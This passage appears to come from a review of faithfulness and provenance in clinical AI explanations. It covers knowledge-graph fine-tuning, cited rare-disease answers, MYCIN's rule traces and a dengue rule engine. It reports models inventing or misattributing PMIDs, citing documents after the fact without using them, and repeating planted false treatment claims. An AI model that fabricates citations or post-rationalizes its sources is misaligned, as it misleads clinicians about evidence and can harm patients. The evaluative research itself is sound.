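Wang and colleagues argue that the graph steers the models towards evidence relevant to the disease instead of codes that merely tend to occur together, and that this helps most when data are scarce. They trained on only 400 or 1,000 visits. Their main measure, AUROC (the same as Yu's AUC), shows how well a model ranks patients.

| Model | AUROC, 400 visits | AUROC, 1,000 visits |
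|---|---|---|
| Llama, fine-tuned on graph-guided chains | 0.668 | 0.700 |
| Gemma, fine-tuned on graph-guided chains | 0.665 | 0.661 |
| Logistic regression | 0.669 | 0.687 |
| XGBoost (many small decision trees) | 0.648 | 0.680 |
| Random forest | 0.616 | 0.657 |
| Llama before fine-tuning | 0.560 | 0.560 |

Fine-tuning clearly helped Llama, but the abstract's claim that the models "outperform strong classical baselines" is harder to support. With 400 visits, Llama tied with logistic regression. With 1,000 visits, it led by 0.012, which is about the spread of logistic regression's results (±0.0105). Wang and colleagues give only a single figure for each language model. Gemma fell behind both logistic regression and XGBoost. Llama's advantage is more convincing on AUPR, which puts more weight on finding the less common positive cases. It scored 0.47, compared with 0.43 for XGBoost.

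The fine-tuned models also have much higher F1 scores, which combine the share of true cases found with the share of alarms that are correct. With 1,000 visits, Llama scored 0.41 and logistic regression 0.12. These scores depend on a cut-off of 0.5, above which a probability counts as a Yes. A classical model may rank patients well but rarely assign a probability that high, and lowering the cut-off could improve its F1 without retraining.

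The best evidence for the graph comes from training Llama on 1,000 visits with different kinds of explanation:

| Explanations used for training | Accuracy | AUROC | AUPR | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With the graph, filtered | 0.854 | 0.700 | 0.469 | 0.406 |
| Without the graph, filtered | 0.861 | 0.664 | 0.464 | 0.436 |
| With the graph, unfiltered | 0.849 | 0.659 | 0.447 | 0.402 |

Adding the graph raised AUROC by 0.036, which means the model correctly ranked about 36 more of every 1,000 pairs made up of one patient with the disease and one without. AUPR barely changed, and the version without the graph had the best accuracy and F1. Wang and colleagues say that adjusting the cut-off could improve accuracy and F1, which is reasonable because AUROC doesn't depend on a cut-off. Repeated training runs would strengthen their case, since a difference of 0.036 between two single runs could be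 partly luck.

MedReason, by Wu and colleagues, adds some support from exam questions. Fine-tuning Llama on its graph-guided reasoning chains raised the model's average score over eight tests from 45.8% to 51.2%. Fine-tuning on chains from an earlier dataset, which GPT-4o had written without a graph, raised it to 49.9%. However, the two datasets also differ in size and content, and the chains written without a graph did better on three of the eight tests.

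Wang and colleagues never fine-tuned Llama on the outcomes alone, so nobody can tell how much of its improvement came from the explanations and how much from seeing the outcomes of several hundred visits. *Rationales Are Not Silver Bullets* (2025) does compare training with and without explanations, using the same settings for both models. In Zelikman and colleagues' commonsense test, a model that they trained on answers alone got 60.0% right, compared with 68.8% after training on its own unaided explanations and 72.5% when they added rationalization, in which the model writes explanations from a known answer. Such explanations can therefore improve accuracy, whether or not they describe how the model reaches its answers.

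### The second hospital

Wang and colleagues also tested the models, without retraining them, on CRADLE, a set of patient records from Emory Healthcare in Atlanta. The task was to predict whether each of 36,611 patients with type 2 diabetes would have a cardiovascular event, such as a heart attack or stroke, within a year of their diabetes diagnosis. Llama's accuracy rose from 0.40 before fine-tuning to 0.75–0.77 after, and Gemma's from 0.51 to 0.72–0.77. In the abstract, they present this as successful transfer to a new cohort.

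However, both models' AUROCs stayed close to 0.5, the level of chance, so the models could hardly distinguish patients who would have an event from those who would not. Llama's AUROC went from 0.517 to 0.518 after training on 400 visits and to 0.535 after 1,000. Gemma's went from 0.505 to 0.502 and then 0.485.

Accuracy can rise without any better ranking because most patients have no event. Cui, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs-based Few-Shot Disease Predictions using EHR*, used a slightly smaller version of the same cohort and reported that 21.4% had an event and 78.6% did not. Imagine a program that ignores the records and answers Yes to a random fraction $q$ of patients. Its expected accuracy is

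$$0.214\,q + 0.786\,(1-q)$$

A program that answers Yes at random for 67% of patients has an accuracy of 0.40, and one that does so for 3% has an accuracy of 0.77, though both have an AUROC of 0.5. These accuracies nearly match Llama's before and after fine-tuning, respectively. A program that answered No for every patient would have an accuracy of 0.786, higher than any model in the test, but would miss every heart attack and stroke.

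Much of the rise therefore probably comes from more frequent No answers, which both the MIMIC-III training and GPT-4o's cautious rules would encourage. Wang and colleagues partly accept this in their discussion, saying that the transfer "mainly shifts the operating point", but they still conclude that the learned decision boundaries generalize across cohorts.

The records do contain usable information, since Xu and colleagues report AUROCs of about 0.68 to 0.71 for earlier models trained on CRADLE itself. Those models had the advantage of training on data from the same hospital, so the comparison isn't equal. Peng and colleagues saw a more severe failure on unfamiliar problems. After training on explanations written with the answer visible, one model's score on a mathematics competition fell from 70.0% to 33.3%. The training data contained little comparable mathematics, which accounts for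 some of the fall, but with a method that reduced the answer's influence on the explanations, the score fell only to 44.2%.

### What the clinicians preferred

An MD professor and an MD/PhD student compared outputs from the fine-tuned Llama and the untuned version for 115 cases, without knowing which model had produced which. They preferred the fine-tuned model's explanation in 96.5% of cases for clarity, 94.8% for relevance and 98.3% for correctness. They said it was better at organizing the evidence by time and made fewer unsupported leaps, while the untuned model was "trigger-happy" in predicting disease.

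These margins are very large, but the comparison provides little evidence about the graph's contribution. Only the fine-tuned model had learned from hundreds of GPT-4o's explanations, so almost any competent training might have given it the advantage. A fair comparison would have been with the Llama trained on filtered chains without the graph.

The clinicians also saw the true outcome. On the MIMIC-III test, the untuned Llama was right 47% of the time and the fine-tuned one about 84–85%, so the clinicians would often have compared an explanation that ended in the right answer with one that ended in the wrong answer. They would be expected to prefer the first, especially because the definition of correctness included consistency with the outcome. Both clinicians rated 55 of the cases so that Wang and colleagues could measure their agreement, but the paper has symbols in place of the agreement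 figures.

### Paths supplied before the diagnosis

A knowledge graph can also give a language model evidence at the time of diagnosis, without using a known answer. *Leveraging Medical Knowledge Graphs Into Large Language Models for Diagnosis Prediction* (Gao, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes DR.KNOWS, a system that searches UMLS, the collection of linked medical vocabularies, for paths that fit a doctor's daily note. A physician first cut the 270 relation types in UMLS to the 107 most useful for diagnosis.

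DR.KNOWS extracts the medical concepts from a clinical note and looks up their neighbours in the graph. A neural network scores each path by how well it fits the note's text and concepts. The system keeps the highest-scoring nodes and extends the search from them, up to two hops. In one example, a note mentions fever, cough and sepsis, and the search reaches "Pneumonia and influenza" and "Respiratory distress syndrome". Gao and colleagues trained the scoring network on notes with known diagnoses, but it scores paths for new notes without being given the diagnoses. They put the highest-scoring paths into the prompt of a language model, which names the likely diagnoses and, in ChatGPT's case, explains its reasoning.

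Many of the paths lead to the wrong concepts. On MIMIC-III notes, with six paths, only 19% of the concepts that DR.KNOWS proposed were correct diagnoses, and it found 37% of the diagnoses it was meant to find. One path led from "drug allergy" to an allergy to a particular drug, although the note stated that the patient had no known drug allergies.

The paths still improved the diagnoses on average. Gao and colleagues scored the overlap between predicted and true diagnoses out of 100. With five worked examples in the prompt, the score of GPT-3.5-Turbo, an old ChatGPT model, rose from 21.0 without paths to 26.0 with them. For T5, a much smaller model that they fine-tuned, the score rose from 26.2 to 27.8. Two trained medical professionals judged ChatGPT's reasoning on 92 notes and found it correct for 51 with paths and 46 without. Gao and colleagues report a highly significant difference (P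 < .001), presumably calculated from the full five-point ratings, because a gap of five notes is too small to produce that P value.

A path in the prompt is part of the model's input, so a researcher can remove it to test whether a diagnosis depends on it. Suppose ChatGPT diagnoses cirrhosis and cites a path that ends in "cirrhosis of liver". The researcher deletes only that path and reruns the model several times, since its output varies. If the diagnosis usually disappears, it depended on the path. If it stays, the path may have been unnecessary, perhaps because the note already made the diagnosis obvious. Deleting an unrelated path would again provide a baseline.

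Gao and colleagues did not run this test. They removed all the paths together and also changed the wording, because the prompt with paths told ChatGPT to imagine being a medical professional "equipped with a knowledge graph". Their comparison gives reasonable evidence that the paths and wording together affect the diagnoses, but it cannot show which path affected which diagnosis. Supplying a path also evidently doesn't ensure that the model will use it. In one of their cases, the prompt contained a path to cirrhosis of the liver, the correct diagnosis, but ChatGPT left it out of its answer.

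The same test would work on Wang and colleagues' models, which also receive graph evidence at test time, but Wang and colleagues report no such test. For the man with the earlier heart attack, a researcher could remove the route from diabetes, keep the diabetes code, and see whether Llama changes its prediction. For their comparison without the graph, Wang and colleagues trained a separate model, so the results show what the graph contributes to training but do not show whether the finished model uses the routes it cites.

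## Cited evidence for rare diseases, and what happens when it is false

DR.KNOWS puts UMLS paths into a prompt without citing studies that a doctor could check. In *The Provenance Gap in Clinical AI*, Ahmed, Dusanic and colleagues (2026) built a knowledge graph that gives a source for each relation. Their system, HEG-TKG, covers three pairs of rare diseases that doctors easily confuse: myasthenia gravis and Lambert-Eaton syndrome, Duchenne and Becker muscular dystrophy, and CIDP and Guillain-Barré syndrome (both inflammations of the nerves). The graph also includes timing. PrimeKG links the protein dystrophin to Duchenne, while HEG-TKG adds that boys with Duchenne lose the ability to walk at about age 9 to 13, and those with Becker at 16 or later.

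### From abstracts to a cited answer

The core of the graph is 101 relations that the first author extracted from clinical guidelines and expert-maintained references such as GeneReviews and OMIM, which describe genetic diseases. The rest comes from PubMed, the main index of medical papers. A search and screening produced 2,011 abstracts, and a language model discarded about half as uninformative. Two language models then independently extracted facts from each remaining abstract, recording each fact as a subject, a relation and an object, with a supporting quotation. Software matched the terms to UMLS, turned phrases such as "late teens" into ages (17 to 19), and applied 18 rules to fix common mistakes, such as recording a gene as "caused by" a disease.

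Each relation has a grade. Gold relations come from the curated sources, silver ones are supported by two papers or two extraction models, and bronze ones were extracted by one model from one paper. Of the 6,316 relations, 231 are gold, 629 silver and 5,456 bronze. Silver is weaker than it sounds when the support comes from two models, because extracting the same relation from the same abstract shows only that their interpretations match. The software also discards any extracted fact that conflicts with a curated one. This protects the graph from extraction errors, but it would also discard the finding of a new trial that overturned a guideline.

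When a doctor asks a question, the software retrieves the relations for the two diseases and adds them to the prompt of GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model, along with each relation's grade, quotation and PMID, the number that identifies a paper in PubMed. The prompt also contains an instruction to copy these tags into the answer. A pediatrician asking about a four-year-old with Duchenne would read that he will lose the ability to walk independently at around 11, followed by "PMID:35501714, BRONZE". The pediatrician can look up that number in PubMed and check the age against the abstract. The grade indicates that the figure depends on a single paper.

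Only 37% of the claims in HEG-TKG's answers have a PMID. Some of the others must come from GPT-4.1's own knowledge, because the prompt instructs it to add clinical knowledge, and by one of the researchers' counts the answers contain 72% of the points they expected while the graph contains 60%. Ahmed and colleagues argue that all the uncited claims are traceable because the system stores the list of relations it supplied for each question, but that list can't show the source of claims the model added itself.

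### The provenance gap

The main experiment used 36 clinical scenarios, with GPT-4.1 writing all the answers. The plain version received only the scenario. The guideline-retrieval version used retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which software searches a collection of documents and adds the best-matching passages to the prompt. It received ten short passages from GeneReviews, OMIM and the same PubMed abstracts. Ahmed and colleagues scored each answer with a formula:

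$$\text{provenance gap} = \max(FC - ETS \times r,\ 0)$$

FC is clinical feature coverage, the share of a checklist of expected points that the answer mentions. ETS is the evidence traceability score, the share of the answer's claims that carry a verifiable PMID. $r$ is a weight for how reliable each system's citations are. A lower gap is better, and negative values count as zero.

| Mean over 36 scenarios | HEG-TKG | Guideline retrieval | Plain GPT-4.1 |
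|---|---|---|---|
| Feature coverage (FC) | 0.717 | 0.688 | 0.743 |
| Traceability (ETS) | 0.372 | 0 | 0 |
| Reliability weight ($r$) | 0.97 | 0.50 | 0.80 |
| Provenance gap | 0.366 | 0.688 | 0.743 |

The differences in coverage are small enough to be chance, so the citations cost little or nothing in content. One of the treatment questions on myasthenia gravis and Lambert-Eaton syndrome makes a convenient example of the formula, because all three systems covered 0.88 of the checklist:

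| System | Actual gap | Gap if 41% of its claims had PMIDs |
|---|---|---|
| HEG-TKG | 0.88 − 0.41 × 0.97 = 0.48 | 0.48 |
| Plain GPT-4.1 | 0.88 − 0 × 0.80 = 0.88 | 0.88 − 0.41 × 0.80 = 0.55 |
| Guideline retrieval | 0.88 − 0 × 0.50 = 0.88 | 0.88 − 0.41 × 0.50 = 0.68 |

The last column shows that the weights alone would put HEG-TKG ahead even if all three systems cited equally often. The researchers chose these weights themselves, and 0.80 is strangely high for the plain model, since they also write that 88% of its author-and-year references point to the wrong papers. The weights hardly affect the ranking, though, because both competitors have an ETS of zero, so $r$ changes only HEG-TKG's score. Recalculated from the published scores, HEG-TKG's mean gap would be about 0.42 with a weight of 0.80 and 0.53 with a weight of 0.50, still the lowest of the three. Guideline retrieval would overtake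 it only if HEG-TKG's weight fell below about 0.08.

The subtraction is a bigger problem than the weights. FC is a share of the checklist and ETS is a share of the answer's claims, so subtracting one from the other doesn't give a meaningful gap. On one Duchenne question, HEG-TKG covered only 0.38 of the checklist and cited only 45% of its claims, yet its gap was zero, the best possible score. An empty answer would also score zero. FC and ETS are more informative when reported separately.

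The zeros for the other two systems are also due in large part to the instructions. The main text describes the prompts as identical except for the evidence, but the supplement shows that only HEG-TKG was asked for PMIDs. The plain model's prompt didn't mention citations. The guideline-retrieval system was asked for phrases like "per GeneReviews", and its passages came without PMIDs, so it had none to copy. According to the abstract, "traceability requires graph structure, not just document access", but nobody tested the obvious alternative of labeling each passage with its PMID and telling the model to copy it.

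Asking a model to cite from memory doesn't work. When the researchers told Claude Opus 4.6 to give a PMID for every claim, it produced 577 distinct PMIDs. Of these, only 15.3% belonged to papers on neuromuscular disease, while 78.9% belonged to papers in unrelated fields and 5.9% didn't exist. A doctor who checked only that each paper existed would have missed most of the irrelevant citations.

### Whether the papers support the claims

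All 203 of HEG-TKG's PMIDs passed the same check, but it only looks for relevant terms in a paper's title or subject headings. To test whether the papers supported the claims, Ahmed and colleagues had GPT-4.1 compare 200 claims with the abstracts they cited. It classed 53% as following from the abstract, 46% as on topic but not stated there, and 1% as contradicted by it. The "99% claim-support agreement" in the paper's abstract adds the first two groups together, which is generous. The full paper may support some claims in the middle group, because a guideline's abstract often just lists the topics it covers. Others were plain errors. For a claim about recovery from Guillain-Barré syndrome, the system cited a paper on myasthenia of the eye muscles and graded it gold.

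Three neurologists rated HEG-TKG's answers as more verifiable than the plain model's, by 0.67 to 1.65 points on a five-point scale. They didn't know which system had written each answer, though the PMIDs would have been a strong clue. Three language models were poor judges of verifiability, giving all three systems nearly equal scores, between 4.3 and 4.6. When the researchers added a report of the PubMed lookups, the scores of the two systems without PMIDs fell to about 1.4, but the new prompt also told the judges to score such answers low. The first scores are more useful because they suggest that the judges had been rating how well referenced the text looked.

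### Fifteen false statements

Ahmed and colleagues also put 15 false statements into HEG-TKG's evidence, five for each pair of diseases. For example, they swapped the antibodies of myasthenia gravis and Lambert-Eaton syndrome, and reversed the ages at which patients with Duchenne and Becker lose the ability to walk. The model still answered correctly in 12 cases (80%), mixed true and false information in one, and followed the false statement in two (13%). With so few cases, the true rate at which it follows false statements could be from 4% to 38%.

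Both failures were about treatment. In one, the model reproduced the false claim that steroids are harmful in Duchenne, where they are standard care. In the other, it reproduced the false claims that steroids are the first choice for Guillain-Barré syndrome and that immunoglobulin, an effective treatment, does nothing. Either error could seriously harm a patient.

The researchers credit the 12 correct answers to what the model had learned in training, but the rest of the prompt could also explain them. Each false statement was one relation among many, and if the prompt still included the true version, the model may have followed the majority of the relations. Removing the true relations and rerunning the questions would distinguish between the two explanations.

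Models are much easier to mislead when all the evidence points the same way. *Faithfulness vs. Safety* (Mo, Venkatayogi and colleagues, 2026) took 203 questions about clinical trials and replaced the treatment in both the questions and the trial reports with a made-up word, an unrelated medicine, an ordinary object or a toxic substance, so that a trial might report good results from heroin. Nine models, including GPT-5-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, mostly accepted the altered trials and answered confidently. They chose "uncertain" more often without the trial reports. Even when the prompt encouraged skepticism, the altered treatments raised each model's rate of "uncertain" answers by less than 13 percentage points on average. The questions asked what the given studies showed, so the models were partly just following the task, but a patient might not be able to tell a summary of those studies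 from an endorsement of the treatment.

The two answers that followed false evidence in the HEG-TKG experiment are the worst results for the patient, but they are also the experiment's best evidence of faithfulness. GPT-4.1 would be very unlikely to have warned against steroids in Duchenne without being told to, so the supplied statement must have driven the answer. The 12 safe answers are weaker support for the citations because the model could reach its conclusion without following the supplied statement. If one of those answers still cited the altered relation, the citation would be wrong about where the claim came from. The published results are grouped by whether the answers repeated the error, and don't include what the correct ones cited.

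It would be better for a model to use its evidence but openly reject any false statement in it. If the model always followed the evidence, it would repeat every mistake, and if it never did, its citations would have no bearing on its answers. HEG-TKG's prompt leaves room for open rejection because it tells GPT-4.1 to begin claims from its own knowledge with "Clinically".

According to Ahmed and colleagues, the citations made all 15 errors detectable. They report no trial in which doctors looked for the errors, so this claim is about what a careful reader could do. In 12 cases the answer was correct and contained no error to find. Where the answer did repeat a falsehood, checking the cited paper would expose a mistake made in transferring information from the paper to the graph, but would seem to confirm a mistake in the paper itself.

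### Citing a source and using it

Tracing a citation can show that the source exists and supports the claim, but the model may have drawn the claim from its training and added the citation afterwards. Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024) call this post-rationalization in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*. They consider a citation faithful only if the model received the document, and the document supports the statement and had a causal effect on it.

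Researchers tested Command R+, a model built to answer questions from documents. They copied a few words from one of its answers into another document in the prompt, then asked the question again. The model now cited the altered document in 57% of cases when it was one the model had judged relevant but not cited, and in 12% of cases when it was a random document.

Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, repeated the test on a smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B, and found a lower rate. In one case, the model correctly answered that Heath Ledger played the Joker and cited an article about him. They then added four words of that answer to the plot summary of a Batman cartoon. The model gave the same answer but cited the plot summary instead. Citations moved this way for 9% to 15% of claims on three question sets based on Wikipedia, and for 3% on a set based on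 other web pages.

They also show why such tests need a run without the planted words. In one version, they planted words in passages that the model already cited for something else. The model cited 100% of these passages without the planted words and 79% to 90% with them, so the planted words do not explain the high rate. Ahmed and colleagues report no comparable baseline for their false statements. The Duchenne case hardly needs one, but the mixed answer, about nerve conduction tests, might have been just as muddled without the false evidence.

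An experiment that altered a model's internal activity suggests how its citations can vary independently of its answers. In *How Do LLMs Cite?*, van Dort and Heuss (2026) asked Llama-3.1-8B simple questions, such as the capital of Uganda, once with a document that contained the answer and once with an irrelevant one. They then copied internal activity from one run into the other. Whether the model cited the document depended heavily on its having detected that the name in the question, "Uganda", also appeared there. Activity at the answer mattered less than they had expected. When they amplified the components involved by 20%, more than 90% of the missing citations appeared, with almost no effect on whether the answers were correct.

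These experiments used general-knowledge questions, and HEG-TKG may do better because each fact reaches the model with its own PMID attached. A researcher could test this by altering a single cited relation. In the Duchenne example, they could change the age at which walking is lost from 11 to 12, remove any other relation that gives the age, and leave the rest alone. If the answer changes to 12, the cited relation supplied the number. If the answer is still 11 and cites the same paper, the number came from somewhere else.

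## A diagnosis system that records the rules it applied

A doctor can check the citations in HEG-TKG's answers, but GPT-4.1 may not have drawn a claim from the source cited for it. Software that reasons only with written rules can avoid this problem by recording each rule it applies. MYCIN, developed at Stanford in the 1970s, was an early example. It used rules from infectious-disease experts to identify the bacteria likely to be causing an infection and to recommend antibiotics.

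Its explanations began partly as a debugging tool, according to *Explanation as a Topic of AI Research*, a history of the project. By 1973, a user could type RULE to see the rule behind the program's current question. Randall Davis, one of the developers, replaced RULE with WHY, which a user could repeat to follow the reasoning up to the program's main goal. He also added HOW, which let the user follow the reasoning back down to the evidence.

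Scott, Clancey and colleagues give an example in *Methods for Generating Explanations*. MYCIN asks whether the patient caught the infection in hospital, and the doctor types WHY. MYCIN replies that it is trying to determine the organism's category. It has already established that the organism is gram-negative (a staining result), rod-shaped and able to grow with or without oxygen. Under Rule 37, if the patient caught such an infection outside hospital, there is "strongly suggestive evidence" that the organism belongs to the Enterobacteriaceae, a family that includes many gut bacteria. When the doctor asks HOW it established the oxygen result, MYCIN cites Rule 27. Asked the same about the stain, it answers "You said so", meaning that the doctor had supplied that result.

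MYCIN could answer these questions because it kept a tree of its goals, with the rules it tried for each goal and whether they succeeded. The record of failed rules let it explain why it had ruled out a diagnosis. When asked why it had ruled out streptococcus, for example, it replied that the relevant rule required a round organism and this one was a rod. Yu's pathway engine starts from a finished prediction, so it has no comparable record of the possibilities the predictor ruled out.

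### Why the rule is true

A record of this kind doesn't explain why a rule is medically correct. Clancey, in *Extensions to Rules for Explanation and Tutoring*, describes discovering this while trying to teach medical students with MYCIN's rules. One rule stops the program from prescribing tetracycline, an antibiotic, to a child under eight, because the drug settles in growing bones and permanently discolors the teeth. MYCIN contained no information about bones or teeth, so its trace could show that the rule had blocked a prescription but not the reason for the rule.

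MYCIN's explanations also left out how the program ordered its rules. It tried the rules for a goal in numerical order, so it could ask about alcoholism before steroids simply because Rule 535 came before Rule 543.

Wick and Thompson (1992), in *Reconstructive expert system explanation*, argued that traces suit the engineers who maintain a system better than the people who use it. They thought a good explanation often has to reorganize the reasoning substantially and add information. Such an explanation would have helped Clancey's students, but because it departs from the trace, it can also misrepresent what the program did.

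According to *Medical Heuristic Learning* (2026), the early systems were also hard to scale and adapt because they depended on knowledge written by hand.

### Three facts about each finding

*Proof-Grounded Patient-Specific Clinical Explanations from Knowledge-Graph Reasoning* (Das, Sil and Sarkar, 2026) returns to recording the rules applied, in a system for diagnosing dengue, malaria and influenza. An upstream program compares a patient's record with a hand-built description of each disease and calculates scores. Das (2026) describes this program separately in *Training-Free Clinical Reasoning through Medical Ontologies and Cognitive Mapping*. The explanation engine then applies rules to the scores, without changing them, and writes a report that may recommend tests or other actions.

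The engine tracks three properties of each finding separately. *Availability* is whether the record contains any measurement of the finding. *Coverage* is how much of the finding the record represents. If the description of a fever consists of its onset, duration and temperature, a record with only the temperature covers a third of it. *Activation* is how closely the measurement matches the disease description, from 0 to 1.

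The dengue trace for one patient, number 152, shows why the distinction is useful:

| Finding | Measured? | Activation for dengue |
|---|---|---|
| Thickened blood (hemoconcentration) | Yes | 1.000 |
| Mildly low platelets | Yes | 0.953 |
| Low white blood cells | Yes | 0 |
| NS1, a protein from the dengue virus | No | – |

A laboratory measured the patient's white-cell count, which doesn't match the low count in the dengue description, but nobody measured NS1. A program that recorded both as "no evidence" could recommend a test that the patient had already had.

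To calculate activation, the upstream program scores the match for each of a finding's $d$ components from 0 to 1. It then combines the matches $q_1, \dots, q_d$ in two ways:

$$c = \frac{\sum_k q_k}{\lVert q\rVert\sqrt{d}}, \qquad \rho = \frac{\lVert q\rVert}{\sqrt{d}}, \qquad \text{activation} = \sqrt{\frac{c^2+\rho^2}{2}}$$

Here $\lVert q\rVert$ is the square root of the sum of the squared matches. $c$ is highest when all the components match equally well, and $\rho$ is highest when they match strongly. If a finding has two components, with matches of 1 and 0.5, then $\lVert q\rVert = \sqrt{1.25} = 1.118$, which gives $c = 0.949$, $\rho = 0.791$ and an activation of 0.873.

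The formula gives high activations to weak matches. If a finding has only one component, $c$ is 1 for any match above zero, so the activation jumps from 0 to at least 0.71. For a finding described as "raised", a laboratory value 1% above the normal range has a match of only 0.04 but an activation of 0.71. With two components, any match above zero gives an activation of at least 0.5. The engine recommends urgent review when a warning sign has an activation of 0.50 or more, so any match above zero is enough for findings with one or two components. This is cautious, but a doctor who saw 0.71 in a report could easily overestimate how abnormal the result was.

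### From a missing finding to a recommended test

Das and colleagues describe four types of rule, which the software implements as ordinary if-then conditions:

| Rule type | Conditions | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Support | An important finding has a measurement and an activation above 0 | The finding is active evidence |
| Partial representation | A finding has a measurement, but its coverage is between 0 and 1 | The finding is only partly represented |
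| Critical gap | A critical finding has no measurement | The evidence for this disease is incomplete |
| Recommendation | There is a critical gap, and the policy lists a test for it | The doctor should order the test |

The name "support" is slightly misleading, since an active finding can also count against a disease if the disease description marks it as exclusionary.

The policy in the last row is a separate list that matches diseases and findings to permitted tests. It has only seven entries: two for dengue, three for malaria and two for influenza. The engine can recommend a test only if a rule's conditions hold and the policy has a matching entry, so it can't recommend a useful test that isn't listed. Patient 152 has no NS1 result, so the engine can recommend an NS1 test if the policy lists one for that missing finding. If the patient already had a negative result, the finding would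 have zero activation but still count as measured, and the engine would not recommend repeating the test.

When the engine recommends an NS1 test, it stores the premises (dengue evidence is missing and the test is in the catalogue), the rule's name, the conclusion and a short reason. Other rules give more general advice. If a warning sign is active, the engine recommends urgent review by a clinician. If none is active and coverage is below 0.80, it recommends rest, oral fluids and a clinician's review. Two clinicians among the authors reviewed and corrected the recommendation policy, but not the disease descriptions or the diagnoses.

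### What the audits checked

The researchers ran the system on six public datasets containing 11,289 patients. It produced one trace per patient for each disease, for a total of 33,867 traces and about 1.7 million entries for individual findings. They compared six numbers in each trace with the upstream program's results, and all 203,202 matched. This structural check shows that the engine copied the scores correctly, but it doesn't test whether the scores were right.

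Another check compared two labels that the upstream program gives each finding. The labels were consistent in 99.29% of entries, but in the other 12,117, one marked the finding as observed and the other as missing. All the disagreements came from five repeated patterns, each involving one finding, one disease and one dataset, so they are better understood as five labeling problems than as thousands of separate errors. In one dengue dataset, the vomiting entry was inconsistent for all 1,018 patients.

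The rules use the "observed" label, so these conflicts cannot trigger an unnecessary test. The opposite mistake would be worse, because if the label wrongly marked an important test as done, the engine would not recommend it and the record would still look consistent. Das and colleagues acknowledge that finding such a mistake would require checking the original patient records.

They also tested the validator, the program that checks finished traces. A validator that accepted everything would report perfect traces too, so they planted faults for it to find. They took 90 traces, from 30 patients and three diseases, and made five faulty copies of each:

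- one with its premises deleted
- one with a false statement about the patient
- one with a rule that doesn't exist
- one with a source file that doesn't exist
- one with a test that isn't in the catalogue

The validator caught all 450 faults and accepted all 90 original traces. This result is better than it may appear, because most of Yu's metrics failed a similar test. *EHR2Trace* (2026), a system for preparing health records for AI models, also uses planted faults to measure what its checks add.

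However, the evidence is weaker than the number 450 suggests. A program that looks up rule names in a list will catch 90 invented names as easily as one, so the test mostly shows that the validator can detect five kinds of fault. All five are conflicts with the system's own records. A rule with a real name but bad medical content would pass, as would a source file that exists but doesn't support the claim. The validator also compares statements about the patient with a saved copy of the engine's output, not with the original record, so it would not catch an error already in that output.

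### When the three facts become one

A further experiment tested whether separating the three facts changes what the engine recommends. It used the same 90 traces, disease scores and policy. In the merged version, a finding counted as missing if it had no measurement, was only partly represented or had zero activation.

Merging changed the recommended actions in 20 of the 90 traces. It removed 10 recommendations for urgent review and added 30 other actions: 10 for oral fluids, 10 for rest, five for NS1 tests and five for influenza PCR tests (PCR detects the virus's genetic material). The lost urgent reviews all came from dengue traces in which thickened blood, a warning sign, was only partly represented. The merged version treated this sign as missing, so the warning rule could not fire. The engine used its advice for low coverage instead, so a patient who might have needed urgent care would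 have been advised to rest and drink fluids.

A milder change, removing only the label "partly represented", changed the wording of all 90 reports but none of the recommended actions. Comparing only the reports would therefore have been a poor way to find the dangerous cases.

The changes affected groups of five or ten traces, and the sample had five patients from each dataset, so the changes probably reflect how particular datasets record a finding. The 20 changed traces are therefore probably closer to a handful of independent cases. The experiment also compares the engine with a deliberately poor version of itself. The result gives good reason to keep the three facts separate, but it does not show that the recommendations are medically correct.

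The experiment is more useful than the larger audits for judging faithfulness because merging the facts changed the input to the recommendation rules, and the recommendations changed as the rules imply. The researchers replayed the rules on both versions and reproduced all 40 added or removed actions.

### How much of the decision the record covers

Some explanations are faithful by construction, meaning that the system produces them in a way that ties them to its decisions. *Towards Faithful Agentic XAI* (2026) calls a tool "inherently faithful" when it reports the result of running the model instead of estimating what the model would do. The paper also warns that such a tool may be less informative than a broader post-hoc explanation.

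The engine comes close to this standard for its recommendations. The same code decides whether to recommend an NS1 test and records that decision, so the record should match the decision unless the code has a bug. Yu's pathways and the written reasoning of Wang and colleagues' models are not linked to the predictions in this way.

The record is still incomplete. The steps for supporting, partial and missing evidence keep at most eight findings each, so the rules may have used findings that the reader never sees. The record of a support step also omits one condition the rule tested, that activation was above zero. These are failures of completeness by the standard of Barez and colleagues. Das and colleagues call the traces partial records of execution. They use "proof" to mean a record that someone can inspect, not one that establishes logical soundness or clinical truth.

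The system also has MYCIN's limitation. Its trace can show that coverage was below 0.80, but not why 0.80 is a sensible cut-off. The researchers cite India's dengue guidelines, which sort patients by severity and warning signs, but acknowledge that the guidelines don't establish the engine's numerical thresholds.

### The diagnosis comes from K-means

The larger gap is that the dengue score in Patient 152's trace doesn't decide whether the system labels the patient as having dengue. The score is 0.4993, which a reader can verify by averaging the three numbers listed with it: 0.1179 for the evidence, and 0.7062 and 0.6737 for similarity to the typical dengue profile.

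The upstream program assigns that label with K-means, a standard method that groups data points so that each is closest to its own group's average. For each dataset, the program divides the patients into two groups using each patient's overall coverage and the three numbers above. It labels the group with the higher average evidence and similarity as positive.

A patient's diagnosis therefore depends on who else is in the dataset. Suppose K-means used only one number, and a patient's value was 0.50. If the other patients had 0.40, 0.45, 0.90 and 0.95, the patient would fall into the lower group and test negative. If the others had 0.10, 0.15, 0.55 and 0.60, the same patient would test positive. The method would also label some people positive in a dataset where nobody had the disease, because it always makes two groups. The rules that the explanation engine records don't include any of this.

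The influenza results show that the trace and the diagnosis can contradict each other. In that dataset, the PCR result matches the recorded outcome exactly, and the upstream program treats a positive PCR as decisive and sets the influenza score to 1. The four numbers that K-means receives don't include this override. The published accuracy figures imply that K-means put roughly 340 of the 1,493 patients with influenza in the negative group. For those patients, a trace could show a decisive finding of influenza next to a diagnosis of no influenza.

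Das also ran an ablation on this dataset. Removing the PCR result, which the program treats as decisive, didn't change any patient's diagnosis. Removing the rapid antigen test as well cut accuracy from 0.906 to 0.539. The antigen test may have been making up for the missing PCR result, like the second heart enzyme in the earlier toy example.

F1 scores ranged from 0.634 to 0.996 across the six datasets. The lowest score came from a dengue dataset made up mostly of blood counts, where the system classified 55.8% of patients correctly, compared with the 68.4% it would have gotten right by labeling every patient positive.

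Das calls the upstream trace "inference-faithful". The term is reasonable for the disease scores, since the trace contains the quantities that produced them, but not for the diagnosis. Das states clearly that the scores and the K-means labels are separate, and leaves tests of explanation faithfulness to future work.

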